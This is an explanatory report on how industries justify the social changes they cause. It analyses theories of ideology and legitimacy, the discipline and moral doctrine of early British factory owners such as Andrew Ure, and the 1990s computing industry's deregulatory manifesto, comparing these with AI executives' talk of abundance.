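# How technology industries justify the social changes they cause, from the factory work ethic to AI abundance

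## What does it mean to say that an industry has an ideology?

Industries that change how people work have usually had defenders who explain why the change is good. In the cotton towns of early nineteenth-century Britain, factory owners and their allies preached steady work as a moral duty and described machinery as a kindness to the worker. In the later twentieth century, people in the computing industry argued that new technology, left largely free, was the main source of human progress. The heads of the companies that now build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, speak of a coming abundance, and some also speak of a basic income for everyone. Historians, sociologists and philosophers often call such accounts ideologies, a word that can mean simply an outlook or can be an accusation.

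Two statements, made 190 years apart, show what the word "ideology" has to cover. Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor and an enthusiast for the factory system, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that every improvement in machinery tends "to supersede human labour altogether, or to diminish its cost". Owners could replace men with women and children, and trained artisans with ordinary labourers. The self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, would "discharge the greater part of the men spinners". Ure cited a factory owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week in wages by doing without nearly forty men paid about 25 shillings each. Yet Ure also called the aim and effect of such improvements "philanthropic", because machines spare workers exhausting and painful tasks.

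Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a comparable passage in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "there will be very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but that the world would grow richer so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before. He cited the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as a precedent for people finding new things to do. Fortune (2026) reported that he has since spoken of "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, while insisting that he is "not a long-term jobs doomer".

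Both men acknowledge the losses but treat them as necessary for progress, and both speak for the people who run the machines. Whether that makes their words ideology depends on how the term is defined.

### An outlook or an accusation

"Ideology" was originally the name of a science of how people form ideas. Eagleton (1994) recounts in *Ideology* that Antoine Destutt de Tracy, a French aristocrat who had joined the revolution, coined the word in prison during the Terror. Tracy and his circle wanted reformers to be able to use this science to replace superstition with reason. Napoleon thought them dreamers and windbags, and blamed them for his defeat in Russia. The word has been used partly as an insult ever since.

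In its neutral sense, an ideology is the set of shared beliefs, values and attitudes through which a group understands its world. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, compare it to a simplified map that shows both how society is laid out and where one ought to go. Engineers who believe that better tools can solve most problems have an ideology in this sense, and so do the trade unionists who oppose them.

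In its critical sense, an ideology is a set of ideas that sustains some people's power by misleading others. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, finds this idea in an 1832 text by William Benbow, an English radical, published three years before Ure's book. Benbow argued that ignorance of their true interests held the people down, and that the ruling classes encouraged this ignorance. Readers more often credit Karl Marx with the theory, but *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds only the beginnings of three different theories in Marx: ideology as part of the "superstructure" of a society, as the ideas of its rulers, and as "false consciousness", a distorted understanding of one's own situation.

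Buchanan and Levinson report that the philosopher Joseph Heath thinks we don't need the critical sense of "ideology" to explain why people put up with a bad bargain. Workers may understand their interests and still stay at home, because picket lines are cold and sometimes dangerous, and each worker would rather somebody else stood on them. Buchanan and Levinson reply that people who regard the existing order as natural never get as far as weighing these drawbacks. Both explanations can be true of different people in the same town. A lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that workers believe the owners, since they may be staying at home for the reasons Heath gives.

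### Content, function and origin

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton reprints, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three grounds for criticizing a belief as ideological: its content is false, its function is to support domination, or its origin is tainted.

Geuss lists several subtle errors in the content of beliefs. People mistake a value judgement for a fact, the interest of one group for the interest of all, or something human beings are doing for a natural process outside human control. They also mistake self-fulfilling beliefs for ordinary ones. If employers think a group of people is lazy and treat its members in ways that make them lazy, the belief comes true, but it cannot then justify the treatment. Claims that a technology is inevitable may be self-fulfilling in the same way, because investors and ministers who believe them may provide the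 money that makes them come true.

Geuss distinguishes beliefs that stabilise power from beliefs that justify it. People who think their rulers are strong and ruthless will resign themselves to being ruled, which keeps the rulers in place, but the belief gives nobody a reason to think the rulers are right. Supporting power is also not always a fault, since a belief that the courts are fair supports power too. A critic who objects to a belief because of its function must therefore argue that the power it supports is unjust or unnecessary.

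The critic also needs evidence about causes. A belief may suit the powerful without existing for that reason, just as rain waters the trees but does not fall because they need water. Buchanan and Levinson use the rain example to explain this kind of reasoning, and they cite the social theorist Jon Elster's complaint that anybody can invent a function for anything. Recent criticism of the AI industry often does not provide that evidence. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) connect the politics of some of AI's backers with a 1997 libertarian book, *The Sovereign Individual*, and argue that the language of "AI safety" often secures legitimacy for private control. They say they are tracing affinities between ideas and outcomes and do not claim to show that the ideas caused the outcomes.

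A belief's origin, taken alone, is the weakest ground for criticizing it. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the "genetic fallacy", since how someone arrived at a claim does not settle whether it is true. In Geuss's example, a man may cultivate a virtuous habit out of vanity, and the habit may still be the right one. A bad origin is a reason to check whether the belief is true. Geuss sees one way it could count for more, which is if people hold a belief only from motives they could not admit to themselves without giving the belief up. He leaves open whether such cases exist.

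A claim can be open to criticism on one of the three grounds but not on another. Suppose a company announces that its vaccine prevents a disease. The company wants sales, so the origin of the claim is suspect. The claim may also help the company defend an extortionate price, so its function is open to criticism. Trials can still show that the vaccine works, but they cannot show that the price is fair, so the step to watch for is the one from "this works" to "our terms are just."

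A claim can also be false without supporting domination. American unions called the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted them, a "slave labor act". The phrase was literally untrue, but it did not strengthen any employer's power. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose essay Eagleton also includes, read it as a metaphor and doubted that the unions or their members ever took it literally.

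We can sort the two statements about displaced workers the same way. Ure was arguing the owners' case both when he wrote that steam engines make cheap goods and when he wrote that the power loom left its attendant "nearly nothing at all to do". Prices could support the first claim, but weavers could contradict the second. Altman forecasts that people will find new work. His position gives him a reason to say so, but that reason isn't evidence for or against the forecast.

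Some philosophers resist this separation. Michael Rosen holds that calling something ideological means calling it false or defective in a very broad sense, so a true but self-serving claim would not count. Buchanan and Levinson, on the other hand, argue that if falsehood alone made an ideology bad, every ideology would be bad, because all of them simplify and leave things out. This report compares claims across two centuries, and the truth of many of them is disputed, so a definition that leaves truth open is more useful. In that sense, a legitimating ideology is a set of ideas that makes an arrangement of power, and the burdens it places on others, appear right or necessary, whether or not the ideas are true or sincerely held.

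Critics are also exposed to ideology, because they live in the society they criticise. The philosophers Buchanan and Levinson find no convincing account of how critics escape its distortions. They suggest studying people who demonstrably did, such as the first British campaigners against slavery, to learn what made it possible.

### When power counts as legitimate

Scholars have long disagreed about whether legitimacy is the belief that those who hold power have a right to it, or the fact that they do. The German sociologist Max Weber studied the belief. In his account, rule is legitimate when the ruled think it is, whether out of respect for tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader or trust in legal rules. Social psychologists still take this approach. Buchanan and Levinson explain that when social psychologists call an idea "legitimizing", they mean only that it causes people to believe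 the social order is legitimate.

David Beetham, a British political theorist, objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that Weber's account turns legitimacy into a matter of opinion, so that a good enough publicity campaign could make any power legitimate. Beetham set three conditions instead. The powerful must acquire and use their power according to the rules; the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful share with their subordinates; and the subordinates must show consent through actions, such as voting or entering an agreement.

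A mill owner with a clear title to the mill easily met Beetham's legal condition. Stories like Ure's are relevant to the condition about shared beliefs. It is unclear how much a man consents by taking the only job in town, and we can't settle that with stories about progress. An opinion poll can measure legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it can supply only part of the evidence that Beetham's definition requires.

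### Excitement, security and fairness

Believing that an owner has the right to rule is not enough to make people work willingly. Boltanski and Chiapello (2006), in *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, started from a similar puzzle in France. Workers and unions were combative between 1968 and 1978, but hardly anyone resisted between 1985 and 1995, when jobs became less secure and incomes less equal. They argue that this was partly because the justification of capitalism had changed in the meantime, which disoriented its critics.

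They call this justification the "spirit of capitalism", the ideology that justifies people's commitment to capitalism and makes that commitment attractive. Pay alone does not secure this commitment, because firms need people, above all managers, to do more than show up. To work, the justification has to offer excitement, which is the prospect of a freer or larger life; security for oneself and one's children; and fairness, which is an account of how the system rewards people justly and serves the common good. They compared about fifty French management texts from 1959–69 with about fifty from 1989–94, and drew on earlier literature for the nineteenth century.

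| Period | Excitement | Security | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late nineteenth century: small family firms | Progress; freedom from the local community | Property, personal ties, charity | A mixture of family and market standards |
| 1940–1970: large industrial companies | Careers and positions of power | Long-term planning, careers, the welfare state | Reward for effectiveness |
| Since the 1980s: network firms, internet, biotech | Creativity, constant change, no authoritarian bosses | Self-management, for those who can adapt | Reward for mobility and for building a network |

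The later entries in the security column describe less security. By the 1990s, the texts offered "employability", the hope of finding the next job, instead of the career that earlier texts had offered.

Boltanski and Chiapello argue that the justification restricts what firms can do, because it gives everyone a standard for judging which profits are fair. If a company says it promotes on merit, its employees can cite that claim when they object to the promotion of the director's unqualified nephew. Critics supply many of these standards, and capitalism has survived partly by adopting some of them.

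Their evidence comes from management texts, most of them by consultants, which show what advisers wanted managers to think. Machinists may have thought something very different. The methods praised in the newer texts affected only about a fifth of French establishments, though these included the largest. The evidence is also limited to France, which they present as a case to test elsewhere. Still, the three demands apply well to other cases as a checklist. Ure promised the factory weaker "good, unfailing wages" and a healthy workshop, which is security. Altman's essay offers plenty of excitement, and in it he asks for cheap and wide access to superintelligence, which is a kind of fairness. He offers little security beyond confidence that people adapt.

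### Shared visions and propaganda

Justifications of this sort concern the present bargain between firms and workers, but much of what technology companies offer lies in the future. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and society, coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for shared visions of the future in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *Shaping the future* (2025), a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 articles that use the idea, quotes Jasanoff's later definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". This means that many people hold the vision, laws and budgets fix it in place, and leaders act it out in speeches and launches. The visions rest on a shared understanding of how people should live and an expectation that science and technology can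 bring that life about. Jasanoff and Kim first applied the term to nations, and by 2015 Jasanoff had extended it to companies and social movements.

A sociotechnical imaginary differs from propaganda, which is a message designed to steer an audience, whether or not its senders believe it. Propaganda is still propaganda if everyone ignores it, but according to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, one person's persuasive vision does not become an imaginary until other people adopt it and start working to make it real. The people who spread an imaginary commonly believe in it too. For example, a minister may fund a reactor because they expect the future it represents.

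Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as "instruments of legitimation" and associates them with state power and the management of dissent. Propaganda can help to spread an imaginary, but the two require different evidence. Showing that something is propaganda requires evidence of the sender's design, while showing that it is an imaginary requires evidence that other people believe it and that money and law follow their belief. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applies the idea to 2024 essays by Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and identifies the same rhetorical moves in both. Barkett grants that close reading cannot establish whether audiences are persuaded, so by Harvard's test the essays alone show only two candidates for an imaginary.

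### Five questions for every story

Mill owners, computer entrepreneurs and AI executives spoke to different publics about different machines. Five questions make their accounts comparable.

- What harm does the speaker admit? Ure named the discharged spinners, and Altman names whole classes of jobs. Outsiders can check an admitted harm against wages and employment, and can look for harms that the speaker left out.
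- What does the speaker promise? Excitement, security and fairness are the headings to look under, and a date makes a promise much easier to test.
- Who or what does the speaker put in charge? Ure held that Providence had destined the factory system to transform the world. Altman writes that "the takeoff has started". Where no person appears to be deciding, Geuss's warning about mistaking human activity for a natural process applies.
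- What does the speaker offer the losers? Ure pointed to the miners, engineers, shipbuilders and sailors whom steam power would employ, which was of limited use to a spinner of fifty.
- What does the speaker ask of government? It may be money, a law, protection from competitors or simply to be left alone. The request shows what the speaker wants the story to achieve, and officials can refuse it even when the story is true.

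## How did factory owners justify industrial work?

The first factory owners needed people to work fixed hours day after day. Few workers in eighteenth-century Britain had worked that way before. Much of what owners and their allies said about the virtue of steady labour was a response to this difficulty.

### Irregular people and regular machines

In *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), the historian E. P. Thompson called the older pattern "task-orientation". People worked until the job was done, so the length of the day depended on the job. A weaver and small farmer near Halifax recorded such days in his diary of 1782–83. On Christmas Eve he wove two yards of cloth before eleven in the morning, then stacked coal and cleaned the kitchen until ten at night. When his cow calved in January, he spent part of one day looking after her and the next walking to Halifax for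 medicine.

Work was as uneven over the week as it was over the day. Shoemakers, tailors, cutlers, colliers and many others took Monday off so regularly that they called it Saint Monday. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, the men spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking, and then everyone, including children, worked fourteen or even sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday. A Methodist preacher who had worked there as a child disapproved of the custom, but thought nobody could have endured the last four days without the easy start.

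Cotton mills needed workers to keep pace with the machinery. A witness told a parliamentary committee that if a dressmaker got up for some fresh air, her seam fell a little behind and no one else had to wait, but in a mill the machinery kept going. Sidney Pollard, an economic historian, collected employers' complaints in *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution* (1963). The potter Josiah Wedgwood wrote in 1772 that his men would go to the wakes, the local summer festival, even if they were sure to go to the devil the next day. McConnel and Kennedy, a large Manchester spinning firm, replaced any spinner who had not appeared within two or three hours of starting time on a Monday. The firm replaced about twenty a week, equal to its whole workforce in a year.

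The effort to change these habits began before the cotton mills. Around 1700 the ironmaster Crowley wrote a code of more than 100,000 words for his works. A "Monitor" recorded each day-worker's comings and goings to the minute. Only the Monitor's clock counted, and its keeper kept it locked up. The thirteen and a half hours of work that Crowley paid for excluded time spent on meals, smoking, singing, quarrelling or reading the news. He complained that some men claimed "a sort of right to loyter" because they worked faster than others.

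Thompson shows that later masters used clocks less scrupulously. At one mill, only the master, his son and one worker had watches, and the master confiscated the worker's because he had told the others the time. A Dundee mill hand remembered managers putting the clocks forward in the morning and back at night.

Reformers also hoped to train workers from childhood. In 1770 William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at the age of four and keeping them employed for at least twelve hours a day, whether or not they earned their keep, so that constant work would come to seem agreeable. Sunday schools taught punctuality along with reading, and the Methodist ones in York fined teachers for being late.

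Thompson thinks that clocks, fines, schools, sermons and money together produced new habits, though this sometimes took generations. He admits that nobody can measure a million workers' sense of time. He has strong evidence of what employers and moralists attempted, but much weaker evidence of what workers thought.

### What employers did when workers disobeyed

In 1833 a royal commission asked factory owners how they made the children they employed obey. Pollard counted the replies from several hundred firms, leaving out vague answers such as "persuasion". Some firms gave more than one method.

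| Method | Replies |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | 353 |
| Fines and deductions | 101 |
| Corporal punishment | 55 |
| Threat of dismissal | 48 |
| Reward or premium | 23 |
| Complaint to parents | 13 |
| Promotion or higher wages | 9 |
| Degrading dress or badge | 3 |
| Confinement to the mill | 2 |
| Kindness | 2 |

Penalties outnumber rewards by 575 to 34. The true imbalance was probably greater, because the employers knew that Parliament was investigating cruelty, and Pollard considers the figure for corporal punishment obviously too low. However, the table doesn't show how much employers relied on doctrine, because an owner who paid for a Sunday school is unlikely to have listed it as a way to make children work faster.

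Adults faced fines too, usually of between two hours' and a day's wages, as well as dismissal and blacklisting. Employers also used pay as an incentive. In 1833 about 47 per cent of the workers in 225 cotton mills were on piece rates, which paid them for what they produced. Piece rates relied on workers doing more for more pay, whereas employers had long assumed that people worked for a fixed income and would stay at home once they had earned it.

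Moral reform was the third method, after penalties and pay. The Strutts and the Arkwrights, two mill-owning families, made all their workers under twenty attend school on Saturday afternoons and Sundays. The cotton firm Horrocks paid a man to stop children loitering in the streets on Sundays. Many firms fined workers for swearing, and one Stockport mill charged five shillings for swearing, singing or being drunk.

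Pollard concludes that, with some honourable exceptions, factory owners promoted morality mainly or only for the sake of discipline. They said little about greed, pride or selfishness, and most did not mind which God their workers worshipped, provided a respectable clergyman was in charge. Pollard is inferring motives from behaviour, but the behaviour fits his conclusion, because a wish to be respectable gave workers a reason to fear fines and value bonuses that they could otherwise ignore.

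The doctrine also affected the owners. Robert Owen, who managed the New Lanark mills in Scotland, hung a block of wood over each machine and turned one of its four coloured sides outwards to show how well the worker had done the day before. His mills made high profits, but few owners copied him. Pollard suggests this was partly because they believed that they had risen through merit and that workers had stayed poor through their own failings. Owners who believed this would not expect much from appeals to a worker's pride. Pollard also points out that if the preaching worked and every worker acquired the owners' virtues, they would all save up and become owners, and nobody would be left to work in the factories.

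### The Protestant ethic

Preachers had praised steady work long before mill owners needed it. In 1673 the Puritan minister Richard Baxter told his readers to treat every minute "as a most precious thing", though Thompson thinks he had merchants and tradesmen in mind. By 1751 Benjamin Franklin could make the case without mentioning God, writing that "Time is Money". The evangelical writer Hannah More addressed the lesson to labourers. In one of her tracts, paying wages on Saturday night reminds a farmer of the Day of Judgement, when no repentance can make a bad week's work good.

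Franklin was also the main example in the best-known theory about religion and work. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Max Weber asked why some people had come to treat making money as a duty. He thought most people had been more like a farm labourer he described, who mowed two and a half measures of land a day for 2.50 marks. When the farmer raised the rate by a quarter, the man mowed only two measures a day, because that still earned him 2.50 marks.

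Weber's explanation begins with the Calvinist belief that God has already decided who will be saved and that nothing a person does can change this. Believers looked anxiously for signs that they were among the chosen, and their pastors advised them to find confidence in tireless work at their calling. Their religion also condemned spending on pleasure, so they put their profits back into their businesses. Later generations kept working and reinvesting in this way even after they lost the faith.

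Weber's theory is about where capitalist conduct came from, and it doesn't claim that factory owners invented a religion to control their workers. Weber also wrote that Protestant asceticism gave employers conscientious workers and reassurance about inequality, but he regarded these as consequences.

Economists have since tested whether Protestantism made places richer, with mixed results. *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, compared the counties of nineteenth-century Prussia. Richer places might have chosen Protestantism, so the study used distance from Wittenberg, where Luther began the Reformation, to isolate the effect of religion. Protestant counties were more prosperous, but higher literacy could account for most of the gap, since Protestants had learned to read in order to read the Bible. Davide Cantoni (2015) followed 272 German cities from 1300 to 1900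 and found that Protestant ones grew no faster than Catholic ones.

A third study, Christoph Basten and Frank Betz's *Beyond Work Ethic* (2013), comes closer to measuring attitudes. It examines a part of western Switzerland that sixteenth-century rulers divided between Protestants and Catholics. In modern referendums, the Protestant side voted less often for more leisure, but it was not reliably richer. Religion may well have influenced how people value work, but the evidence that this made regions rich is weak. None of these studies tests whether sermons made mill workers more punctual.

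### Andrew Ure's defence of the factory

By the 1830s owners had to justify themselves to Parliament as well as to their workers. In 1832 a House of Commons committee under Michael Sadler, who supported a ten-hour working day limit, published more than 600 pages of evidence on the mistreatment of factory children. Mill owners and their allies called the evidence one-sided, and the government sent commissioners to the factory districts to investigate again. In July 1833 the Commons voted by 238 to 93 to protect only those too young to protect themselves and to let adults decide for themselves. The resulting Factory Act barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and those under eighteen to 69, and created a small group of inspectors.

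Ure published *The Philosophy of Manufactures* two years later. He had taught science to practical men for 25 years, and former pupils who now owned or managed factories had asked him to write the book. He prepared by touring the mills for several months as a welcome guest of their owners. The book makes four main claims.

**Machines lighten labour.** Ure argued that the steam engine did the hard work and left its attendants long rests. Most factory children mended broken threads on spinning mules. The mule's carriage rolled out and back, and the children had nothing to do for part of each cycle. A spinner told one of the commissioners that he had read several books during these breaks. Ure also argued that machine work was better for the mind, because a machine-minder could learn a new machine quickly and move between tasks, whereas the old division of labour had condemned a man to shaping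 pinheads all his life.

**Ure saw skilled workers as the obstacle.** The more skilful the workman, he wrote, "the more self-willed and intractable he is apt to become". He thought training people to give up their irregular habits had been harder than building the machines, and that it was nearly impossible to make good factory hands of anyone past puberty. His main example was the self-acting mule, which could spin without skilled men. Mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts to invent such a machine during a strike around Hyde and Stalybridge, and he produced one within months. Workers called it the Iron Man. Ure concluded that, once capital had science on its side, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

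This conflicts with Ure's claim that the constant aim of such improvements was philanthropic. A machine may both spare people effort and break their union, but Ure himself says the buyers wanted to break the union. He also blamed the spinners' union when owners doubled the length of their ordinary spinning mules so that one man could do the work of two or three. He argued that the owners would not have done this for a long time if the union had demanded less. The men who lost their jobs could find work on power looms at fifteen shillings a week, ten less than the Stockport spinners earned, if they would "condescend" to it.

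**The critics are envious or ignorant.** Ure argued that landowners resented a new class that had "suddenly grown into political importance", and that politicians knew nothing about factories. London doctors, he said, had described to Sadler's committee the diseases of mills they had never entered. He was harshest on the spinners' union, which he accused of inventing stories of cruelty to win a shorter working day, hoping that scarcer yarn would raise wages.

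Some of these points had merit. Only three of Sadler's 89 witnesses came directly from Manchester, the largest manufacturing town. Spinners usually hired the children who assisted them, so the person who hit a child was often another worker. But a spinner's wish for higher wages had no bearing on whether twelve hours in a mill harmed a ten-year-old. Ure wrote that he never saw a child struck during months of unannounced visits to spinning rooms, and that the children resembled "lively elves" at play. However, fifty-five firms had just told the royal commission that they used corporal punishment.

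Ure, following Edward Tufnell, one of the commissioners, argued that mill work could not be harmful because respectable people in Lancashire sent their own children into the mills. By this reasoning, if doctors or mortality tables indicated otherwise, they must be wrong, so no evidence could count against the argument. Parents' choices are evidence, but parents who need the wages may send a child into a harmful job.

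Ure argued that religion made good workers. He observed that factories made it easy for workers to organise by bringing them together in large numbers, and that good wages gave them the money to do it. Without moral training, he thought, they would come to see their employer as an enemy. He therefore urged every owner "to organize his moral machinery on equally sound principles with his mechanical". He admired the Stockport Sunday school, built mainly with mill owners' money, where he saw between four and five thousand pupils. He also reported that spinners preferred assistants from infant schools because they were more obedient. The first lesson for everyone, in his view, was to expect happiness chiefly in the next life. Ure seems to have believed this sincerely, and he saw no conflict between its truth and its usefulness to business.

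He mostly wanted the government to leave markets alone. He opposed any limit on adults' working hours and complained that the 1833 Act starved the families it was meant to help. He was consistent in this, since he also wanted Parliament to stop protecting landowners with duties on imported grain.

### Poverty as a fault of character

The state still intervened in the lives of the poor. In 1834, between the Factory Act and Ure's book, Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act. Until then, parishes had often topped up low wages or supported people in their own homes. The commissioners who designed the reform believed that this rewarded idleness and kept wages down. They proposed the principle of "less eligibility", which required life on relief to be less attractive than the life of the poorest independent labourer. Able-bodied people who asked for help were to receive it only in a workhouse,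 under strict rules and usually apart from their families.

The new Poor Law turned the work ethic into a test for relief. Its supporters reasoned that anyone who was truly destitute would accept the workhouse, and that anyone who refused must be able to find work. The test could make sense for a man avoiding a job, but it didn't help a handloom weaver whose trade had collapsed, or a whole town in a slump. Many local officials knew this and went on giving relief outside the workhouse. People in the industrial north protested fiercely, and some campaigners for the ten-hour day also campaigned against the law.

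Samuel Smiles offered a kinder version of the same doctrine. His book *Self-Help* (1859) grew out of talks he gave in Leeds to young working men who had started their own evening class. It describes engineers, inventors and potters who rose through perseverance, and it sold about 20,000 copies in its first year. Smiles had edited a radical newspaper and supported wider voting rights, and he later protested that readers who saw the book as a defence of selfishness had misunderstood it. Still, he drew the political conclusion that "no laws, however stringent, can make the idle industrious".

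Smiles used real men as examples, but he chose them because they had succeeded, so they could not show what perseverance does for most people. A diligent spinner who lost his job to the Iron Man would not have appeared in the book. Smiles was still more generous than Ure, because he told workers they had the same capacities as their employers, while Ure wanted machines that made those capacities unnecessary.

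### How managers elsewhere justified their authority

If machinery alone had produced this doctrine, we would expect managers in every industrial country to have preached it. In *Work and Authority in Industry*, the sociologist Reinhard Bendix (1965) compared England and Russia in the early stages of industrialisation, and then the United States and the Soviet bloc once large organisations ran their industries.

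English manufacturers were a rising class who had to defend themselves against the landed aristocracy. They claimed that their success entitled them to authority, and told workers that they too could and should depend on themselves. In tsarist Russia, the government supervised both employers and workers, so employers justified their authority as part of the tsar's and demanded submission more than self-improvement. American businessmen at first treated success as proof of superior fitness. That argument became less convincing as firms grew and salaried managers replaced founders, and managers began to talk about cooperation and the psychology of the workplace. In communist East Germany, the ruling party claimed that it already represented the workers, which left workers little ground for opposing its managers.

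All these managers needed people to turn up and obey, but the reasons they gave depended on who led industrialisation and how much independence the state allowed managers. This is evidence against the idea that the English work ethic was simply what machines required. However, four countries are too few to prove a general law, and what managers published may differ from what foremen said on the factory floor.

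### The workers' version

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that the work ethic was not originally an employers' doctrine. In *How Conservatives Hijacked the Work Ethic and Turned It Against Workers*, a chapter of her book *Hijacked* (2023), she says it had two sides, which later writers separated. The pro-worker side held that the idle rich neglect the duty to do useful work as much as the idle poor do, and that because work deserves respect, the people who do it should enjoy its fruits. Adam Smith, Thomas Paine, John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx developed this side.

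Writers on the other side assigned the duty to work to the poor and the rewards to property owners. Anderson counts among them the theologian William Paley, who advised the poor to be content, and she treats the welfare reform of 1834 and British policy in the Irish famine as applications of their doctrine. She traces social democracy and social insurance back to the pro-worker ethic. To the conservative ethic she traces what she calls neoliberalism, the free-market politics of recent decades, including its welfare policy.

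Pro-worker and harsh versions of the work ethic were probably both available from early on, with people taking up the one that suited them. John Locke, whom Anderson credits with promoting the pro-worker version, also came to believe that unemployed people needed harsh punishment, a view she calls a "moral disaster", according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Hijacked*. Crowley was deducting his workers' smoking time while Locke was still alive. This record is more mixed than the book's title implies, since "hijacked" suggests that someone stole a doctrine that had once been on the workers' side. Anderson's history gives us a reason to examine modern welfare rules, but a rule isn't wrong just because it descends from a cruel one, so the case against such rules has to rest on what they do now.

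Workers and their allies used the doctrine against those who preached it. In 1805 the physician Charles Hall observed that people had different names for leisure depending on who enjoyed it. "In the poor it is called idleness, the cause of all mischief," he wrote, in a passage that Pollard quotes. Thomas Hodgskin, a former naval officer who lectured to London artisans, went further in *Labour Defended against the Claims of Capital* (1825). He argued that machines are themselves the product of labour and do nothing until other workers use them, so the capitalist who merely owns them has no claim to the profit. He foresaw no peace "till productive industry alone be opulent, and till idleness alone be poor".

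Hodgskin accepted the factory owners' moral premise that industry deserves reward and idleness does not, but he applied it to the owners themselves. Their best reply was that owners work too, by organising production and bearing its risks. Ure argued this way when he praised Arkwright, who had built machines and drilled a workforce. The argument may justify a manager's salary or an inventor's fortune, but it is a weaker justification for the profits of an investor who never visits the mill.

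Workers also learned to value time and demanded more of it for themselves. According to Thompson, the first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time was important, the second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for extra pay for overtime. On a placard from around the 1830s, strikers in Todmorden threatened to ask a mill's engine-tender when someone had last given him a drink for running the engine ten minutes past quitting time. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Mills could rarely run without them, so over the following years many of the men went home earlier too.

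## What did the computing industry promise, and what did it ask of governments?

In the 1960s many Americans thought of computers as machines for managing people. In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at the University of California at Berkeley punched "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them round their necks. One wore a sign asking others not to "fold, bend, spindle or mutilate" him, a joke on the cards' handling instructions. Thirty years later, investors, politicians and some former hippies described computers as the way to escape bureaucracy. Unlike Ure, who had praised machines for making workers docile, the computing industry promised that its machines would make people free. Many of its admirers asked governments not to interfere.

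### From punch cards to personal computers

The historian Fred Turner tried to explain this reversal in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He acknowledges that part of the explanation is technical, because computers shrank from the size of a room to the size of a notebook. But smaller computers don't necessarily free people. In an office they can tie employees more closely to the firm, and at home they help shops collect information about their customers.

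Turner's explanation starts with a split in the 1960s counterculture. The New Left marched, organised and tried to change the government. The people he calls the New Communalists gave up on politics and hoped to change society through shared consciousness and small-scale tools. In an interview with Sun, *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, he estimated that 750,000 to a million Americans moved into communes between 1966 and 1973.

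Stewart Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. It listed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and the works of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control through communication. By Turner's count, about 80 per cent of the entries were books. The catalogue offered little help with running a farm but a great deal about seeing the world as a network of information. Brand later brought engineers, ex-hippies, executives and journalists together on the WELL, an online discussion system he started in 1985, and members of his circle helped to create *Wired* magazine in 1993. Brand and his circle popularised the ideas of the "personal" computer, the "virtual community" and the "electronic frontier".

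The New Communalists had embraced technology and enterprise from the start, so Turner rejects the common account that business co-opted the hippies. Their hopes were probably sincere, since Brand was recommending calculators to communes long before there was an internet industry to defend. But their hopes also reflected who they were. Turner told Sun that the communes were heavily segregated by race and dominated by charismatic men, and he thinks that people who can move easily through the world find it easy to imagine one without bodies or borders.

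By the mid-1990s, enthusiasts for this vision were telling workers that in the "New Economy" they could no longer count on their employers and would have to become entrepreneurs, moving from team to team and constantly educating themselves. Boltanski and Chiapello found much the same advice in French management texts of those years.

### The optimists in their own words

Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) called *Cyberspace and the American Dream* a "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". Esther Dyson published a technology newsletter, George Gilder wrote books praising enterprise, George Keyworth had been President Reagan's science adviser, and Alvin Toffler was a bestselling futurist. The Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to Newt Gingrich, published the document. Gingrich, a Republican, became Speaker of the House of Representatives in 1995.

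They divided history into three waves: farming, industry and knowledge. They argued that industry had needed standard products and large bureaucracies but a knowledge economy would not, so government could shrink by half or more. They thought only the transition was open to argument, "for the Third Wave will arrive", and called their opponents "partisans of the industrial past". Yet they also wrote that the Third Wave would not fulfil its potential unless its supporters gained political dominance and repealed the old laws, which implies that the version they wanted was not inevitable.

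Their best argument concerned what they called dynamic competition, which produces the car rather than a faster horse. IBM had more than half the world computer market in 1980, but dozens of start-ups then overtook it in personal computers without any government planning it. They concluded that Washington should "massively" deregulate telecommunications and computing, replace controls on prices and market entry with antitrust law, let businesses write off computers faster against tax, and allow telephone and cable companies to join their networks. They admitted that dynamic competition creates "winners and losers on a massive scale", but the only allowance they requested for the losers was time for investors in regulated monopolies to adjust.

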